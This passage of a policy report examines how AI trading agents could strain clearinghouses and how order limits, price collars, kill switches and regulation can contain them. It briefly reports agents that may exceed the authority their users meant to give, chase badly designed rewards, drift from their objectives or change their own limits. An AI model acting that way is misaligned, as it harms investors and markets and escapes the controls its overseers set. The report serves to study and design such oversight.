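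Finding the cash in time could be harder, because a bank cannot immediately spend all its capital. Clearinghouses usually call on surviving members after a sharp price move, when those members are already paying more margin on their own trades and covering clients who have run out of money. In the Bank of England's scenario, British clearinghouses demand about £90 billion of variation margin and £8.4 billion of extra initial margin. The Bank found that major banks with ample liquid assets faced the biggest demands, but other firms might have to sell assets or borrow against them. Those sales could start a margin spiral.

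A shared AI fault would add to this strain. Suppose the bank facing $160 million of calls normally has $200 million of spare cash, but its own agents lost $100 million through the same fault that bankrupted the other five members. The bank is still solvent but $60 million short of the cash it needs. If it misses a payment, the clearinghouse can declare it in default and ask the remaining survivors for more money.

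The CFTC found that the variety of members' positions gave some protection. Even when it multiplied price moves by five, each of the three defaulters on average left an unpaid loss at only three clearing services. The worst combination of scenario and defaulters was also different at every service. An AI model that traded shares, oil and bonds for the same bank could reduce this variety if it misjudged all three at once.

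In November 2025, 38 clearinghouses took part in a drill based on the default of one major member. The Bank of England (2026) reported no major setbacks, but participants wanted clearinghouses to use more similar communication channels and auction systems. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* describes such drills as a more severe test than separate exercises, but this one did not involve several members failing together. With five defaulters, the same bank staff might have to value and bid for five portfolios at dozens of clearinghouses.

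### Losses that no member's default has caused

A clearinghouse can also lose money through its own mistakes. Suppose an AI tool it uses for payments sends $400 million to the wrong accounts and the clearinghouse cannot recover the money. No member has defaulted, so the default fund is generally unavailable. McLaughlin and Berndsen explain that a clearinghouse cannot pass such a loss to its members unless they agreed to this beforehand.

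European rules require a clearinghouse to hold capital worth 15% of its annual revenue for these losses. A clearinghouse with $500 million of revenue would hold $75 million. If half its revenue is profit, a year's profit adds $250 million, but the mistaken payments would still exceed the combined $325 million by $75 million.

McLaughlin and Berndsen estimate that a loss larger than both amounts has a probability of only about 0.015%. They assume that the required capital is enough 99.9% of the time, and that larger losses become rarer at a rate seen in other businesses:

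0.1% × (15% ÷ 65%)^1.28 = about 0.015%

The 65% is the required capital plus the year's profit, as a share of revenue. The calculation is correct, but the result depends on the 99.9%, which comes from the purpose of the regulation and not from clearinghouses' records. The evidence given for it is that fraud caused two clearinghouse failures in 50 years, or about 0.015% per business day.

That comparison is misleading because 99.9% in rules of this kind normally refers to a whole year. Two failures in 50 years is a rate of 4% a year for the industry. Even if 60 clearinghouses had operated the whole time, the rate for each would have been about 0.07% a year, more than four times the estimate. Past frauds are also a poor guide to faults in AI systems that clearinghouses have only recently begun to use.

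Regulators have doubts about this capital too. CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2025) reviewed 34 clearinghouses, payment systems and similar institutions and found serious problems in how they calculated the capital they needed for such losses. CPMI-IOSCO's *FMIs’ management of general business risks and general business losses* (2025) therefore proposed more detailed guidance. WFE, which represents exchanges and clearinghouses, replied that the guidance was not clearly necessary and could in practice create new capital requirements. The review's findings are still a good reason for the guidance.

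ISDA and FIA argue that charging members for these losses would make a clearinghouse's owners and managers less careful. Both associations represent firms that would have to pay, but their argument is sound because members have little control over the clearinghouse's software.

One incident could cause both kinds of loss. Suppose a cloud computing company that serves a clearinghouse and five of its members goes offline for a day. If the outage stops a member from paying, the clearinghouse may declare a default, and the default fund can cover the resulting loss. The clearinghouse would pay for its own repairs and legal claims from its own capital. A faulty margin model usually causes a loss only when a member defaults, and the default fund then pays, as it did at Nasdaq Clearing in 2018.

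British authorities are paying more attention to suppliers that many financial firms share. The Bank of England warned in June 2026 that advances in AI were amplifying the risks of cyberattacks and dependence on outside companies. Its 2026 exercises include a long disruption at a major cloud provider. Since January 2025, Britain has also had rules for outside companies whose failure could threaten financial stability, but they apply only to companies the Treasury has designated. In June 2026 the Treasury expected to make the first designations before the end of the year. An AI developer whose model many trading firms used could face these rules, but only if the Treasury designated it.

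## Order limits, kill switches and other controls that act before margin

Margin and default funds deal with trades an agent has already made. Brokers and exchanges can reject an order before it trades, in a fraction of a second instead of hours. This can prevent losses that margin does not cover, including money lost at execution and harm to other investors.

### One order on its way to the exchange

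Suppose a fund's AI agent misreads a price and tries to buy a million shares of a large American company at $50 each when they are trading at $40. The first check should be in the fund's own software, outside the AI model.

The order then goes to the fund's broker. If the broker blocks orders above $5 million, it will reject this $50 million order. The agent might try again with 10,000 shares, worth $500,000. That order is under the limit, but the broker can also apply a price collar, which limits how far an order's price can be from the market price. With a 5% collar, the agent can bid at most $42.

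If the agent bids $41.90, each order for 10,000 shares costs up to $419,000 and passes both checks. The broker's credit limit still applies, because it covers the account's total exposure. A $20 million limit would stop the agent after 47 orders.

American exchanges apply their own price band, based on the average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band extends 5% above and below that average, so while the average is $40, nobody can buy the shares for more than $42. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the shares pauses for five minutes. Because the band moves with the average, a price that climbed steadily by 4% every five minutes would be 27% higher after half an hour without causing a pause.

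The market-wide circuit breaker would not help here. It halts trading in all American shares when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. It does not respond to rising prices, and one company's shares cannot move the index by 7%.

The last option is a kill switch, which would stop further buying but leave the fund with the shares the agent has already bought.

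| Control | What it measures | How fast it acts | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's order limits | Each order's size and price, and the account's total exposure | Before the order reaches the exchange | The broker's software |
| Exchange price band | Distance from the recent average price | Immediately | The exchange's software |
| Pause in one share | Time spent at the edge of the band | After 15 seconds | The exchange's software |
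| Market-wide circuit breaker | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | As soon as the index reaches the threshold | The exchanges' software |
| Kill switch | Whatever its operator monitors | Almost immediately if automatic, often minutes if a person decides | The trading firm, its broker or, in some markets, the exchange |

If an agent buys $1 million of shares a second, an automatic $20 million limit takes effect after 20 seconds. Without the limit, if a person needs a minute to notice the problem and another to use the kill switch, the agent will have bought $120 million.

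### The American market access rule

Some American brokers used to let clients send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. The rule covers brokers who trade directly on an exchange, including those who give customers direct access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*).

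The rule requires a broker to set credit or capital limits in advance and to reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. Knight Capital broke this rule in 2012, when its $2 million account limit could not block orders.

According to SEC staff, the broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorised persons and give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. The limits must generally be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". This requirement is probably the most useful part of the rule for containing AI agents, because neither the agent nor its owner can raise the limits.

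The rule does not require anyone to test the agent, so its protection does not depend on the agent behaving as it did in tests. A $20 million limit still applies if the agent switches to a new strategy. The weakness is that brokers choose the limits. According to Mondaq, the SEC did not want a single standard because a broker for individuals needs different controls from one that serves trading firms. A broker that set a $1 billion limit for a $10 million fund would probably be breaking the rule, but regulators might not find out until something went wrong.

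American regulators have issued little guidance on AI agents. Ruppert reports in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that members of FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, are starting to explore several types of agent, including ones that devise and execute trades. Ruppert warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, and that a badly designed reward could lead it to harm investors or markets. The article creates no new requirements but reminds brokers that existing rules apply. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its decisions and how to restrict its actions.

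### Testing and limits in the European Union

European rules require firms to test trading algorithms as well as limit their orders. The main law is MiFID II, and most of the details are in a set of technical standards called RTS 6. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing on how national regulators should supervise firms under these rules. The briefing followed a review of firms' controls, prompted by the fall in Nordic shares on the day of Citigroup's mistaken sale in May 2022. The review found that most firms had controls on their orders, but the controls were not always robust.

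The EU counts trading as algorithmic if a computer decides any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves the order before it goes to the exchange. AI trading agents clearly fit this definition, but not the one in the Korean guideline of 2014.

A firm must normally have five kinds of limit for each financial instrument:

- a price collar
- a maximum value per order
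- a maximum number of shares or contracts per order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat itself before the system shuts it off

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override by themselves, from soft blocks, which are warnings. Hard blocks are compulsory. Traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting a large order into small pieces, so the firm has to check the original order, each piece and the running total.

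The firm must also have a kill switch. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithms in real time, and the firm's systems must produce alerts within five seconds.

Firms must test an algorithm before using it and again after every material change. ESMA recommends that they consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component, replace an outside supplier or start trading a new kind of asset. It also warns that small adjustments can add up. If an agent went through 20 updates that each seemed minor but made its typical order 5% larger, its final orders would be more than two and a half times the original size.

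An agent's behaviour can also change without an update. It might read a kind of news that was absent from its tests, or keep notes on past trades and gradually draw a bad lesson from them. The European rules are unclear on whether such notes count as a material change. The firm could treat them as one or erase them regularly, but tests still could not cover everything the agent might read.

Limits are therefore more dependable than tests for this problem. ESMA advises firms to set limits with the full range of possible trading signals in mind, including those from generative AI and reinforcement learning. A firm that buys its AI from a supplier remains fully responsible for following the rules and must be able to suspend the system without the supplier's consent.

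The briefing explains binding laws but is not binding itself. The EU's separate AI Act does not currently classify AI used in algorithmic trading as high-risk, a classification that would bring much stricter obligations.

### Sarah Breeden's speech of June 2026

In 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* said that controls within individual firms, backed by supervision, could help reduce the risks of AI agents. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden questioned whether this would be enough in a speech on 30 June 2026. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

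Breeden's main concern about trading was that agents might respond alike to the same prompts or events and make a stressed market more volatile, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones. Regulators would then need to ask whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain the agents.

Breeden also doubted that a person could oversee every action an agent takes. An agent that proposes one trade a minute makes 390 proposals in an American trading day, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than three hours. People also approve things out of habit, as the Citigroup trader did with hundreds of warnings. A person could more realistically set the limits and approve only unusually large orders.

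Breeden's speech raised the possibility of kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash, but only as a question that simulations such as Project Logos could explore. Seers, reporting for Reuters, went further, describing the switches as under consideration and saying the Bank had signalled a need for AI-specific regulation.

A switch that stopped only faulty agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from them. Otherwise, an exchange would have to halt trading for everyone, as circuit breakers already do. The main difference would be that officials could trigger the halt on evidence of a faulty model, before prices had fallen by 7%.

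In September, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026). Two months later, the Bank wrote in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups. Its Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with agents' authority, according to Business Quarter. The Financial Stability Board has drawn up 12 practices for responsible use of AI, covering areas such as testing and incident management.

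The Bank had apparently not decided by early December whether a market-wide kill switch is needed. Waiting is reasonable while few agents trade large sums, but exchanges could not start identifying agents' orders during a crash.

### Limits based on collateral already posted

Order limits would protect a clearinghouse better if they depended on the money a trader had already deposited. After HanMag's default, ISDA asked the Korea Exchange to reject trades beyond a member's financial capacity. In the United States, a CFTC rule requires clearing members to set limits for each futures account, based on factors such as order size and margin requirements, and to screen electronic orders automatically. Foster and Sherman mentioned limits for AI agents in their letter to the SEC but did not propose specific ones.

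The HanMag and Knight cases suggest a stricter version, in which a broker accepts an order only if the account already holds enough collateral for both the initial margin and the worst price the collar allows:

Free collateral needed = order value × (margin rate + price collar)

With a margin rate of 3.3% and a 5% collar, a fund would need $8.3 million to order $100 million of index futures, so a fund with $10 million could order about $120 million at a time. If the order filled at the market price, the broker could release the $6 million it had reserved against a bad price, and the fund could buy more, up to a total of about $300 million.

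This limit would work even if an agent repeatedly overpaid by 5% for $10 million of futures and resold them at the market price. Each round would lose $500,000, which the broker would deduct immediately, and the next order would require $830,000 of free collateral. The broker would stop the agent after 19 rounds, when the fund still had $500,000 left. Nobody else would have to cover a debt, but the fund would have lost 95% of its money. To protect itself, the fund would need a separate loss limit, such as $1 million a day, which would stop the agent after two rounds.

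The rule would force traders to keep more cash idle. A fund that owns shares through one broker and hedges them with futures through another would also have to post collateral for the full risk of the futures, because the second broker would not see the shares.

Like ordinary margin, this limit would hardly restrain an agent with a rich owner. Harm to other investors depends more on an order's size relative to normal trading, so brokers would also need a limit based on volume, which Citigroup lacked for its mistaken orders.

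### Labels, higher margin and liability

EU law already requires exchanges to be able to identify algorithmic orders and the algorithm behind each one. But the identifying code a firm gives its algorithm doesn't show whether other firms use the same AI model. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee said in its November assessment that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

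A label that named the AI model and stayed with the trade after clearing would go further. The committee did not propose this label, which is an inference from the danger of a shared fault. If five members' agents used the same model and each held $400 million of the same futures, the clearinghouse could see that one model controlled $2 billion. But firms might mislabel orders, and one agent may use several models. Other traders could also exploit a model whose trading patterns they knew, so only exchanges, clearinghouses and regulators should see the labels.

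The idea of charging higher margin on accounts that AI agents control is also an inference from the cases. A 50% surcharge would raise margin on index futures from 3.3% to about 5%, so a fund with $10 million could hold $200 million of futures instead of $300 million. That would reduce the possible debt but do little to prevent losses at execution or restrain agents with rich owners. If the surcharge applied only to fully autonomous accounts, owners could avoid it by paying someone to approve every order without reading it.

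It would be better to base the surcharge on the quality of the account's controls. An agent with hard limits it cannot change and a tested kill switch may be safer than a person without them. NSCC can lower its margin-call triggers for members with weak operational capabilities, which is a partial precedent.

Margin does not compensate for harm done through prices, but making the agent's owner liable could help. Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading went wrong. The European rules keep the regulated firm responsible even when a supplier provides the algorithm. However, responsibility to a regulator does not necessarily compensate injured investors. The Financial Policy Committee regarded liability and compensation for automated transactions as unresolved, and Foster and Sherman asked the SEC what liability an agent's developer might face.

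The cases suggest making owners compensate investors even when the owners tested the agent carefully, because an agent can fail without anyone being negligent. Courts would struggle to determine how much of a price fall the agent caused. Compensation also depends on the owner having money left. If a fund with $10 million causes $30 million of harm, investors will recover at most a third, and less if the agent has also lost some of the fund's money.

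### When limits fail or make things worse

Stopping an agent can leave its owner with more risk. Suppose a bank buys $200 million of shares from a client, and its agent starts selling index futures as a hedge. A limit stops the agent after it has sold $50 million. If the market falls 4% before the bank's staff take over, the unhedged $150 million loses $6 million. The broker could still allow orders that reduce risk, but it would have to know about the shares, which may be in an account elsewhere.

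Stopping many agents at once can remove the buyers a falling market needs. Suppose ten trading firms each have $6 million of buy orders waiting, and eight of them use the same AI model. A kill switch for that model would cut the total from $60 million to $12 million, and a $20 million sale that the market could have absorbed would use up every remaining order. Briefly pausing all trading may be safer because it gives other buyers time to arrive, as CME's five-second pause did in 2010.

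Many small orders can each pass every limit even when their total is large. If 20,000 customers' agents each buy $5,000 of the same stock, they spend $100 million, but no single order looks unusual. If all the customers used one broker, it could notice the total, though it might have no reason to limit purchases they had paid for in full. If they were spread evenly across five brokers, each would see only $20 million. The EU's check on split orders would not help, because the customers are acting separately. The exchange's price band could still take effect, since it does not depend on who sent the orders.

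Rules written specifically for AI may also go out of date quickly. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* quotes the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority as saying that legislation "will never keep up" and that traditional rule-making no longer works in some areas. A rule for accounts that use language models would miss agents trained only by reinforcement learning, and it might cover a customer who asks a chatbot for advice and then places the order personally.

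The EU's definition of algorithmic trading largely avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the computer decides, not how it works. Regulators could write a requirement for hard limits in the same way. It would apply whenever a program chooses an order's price, size or timing, and it would forbid giving that program the power to change its own limits.
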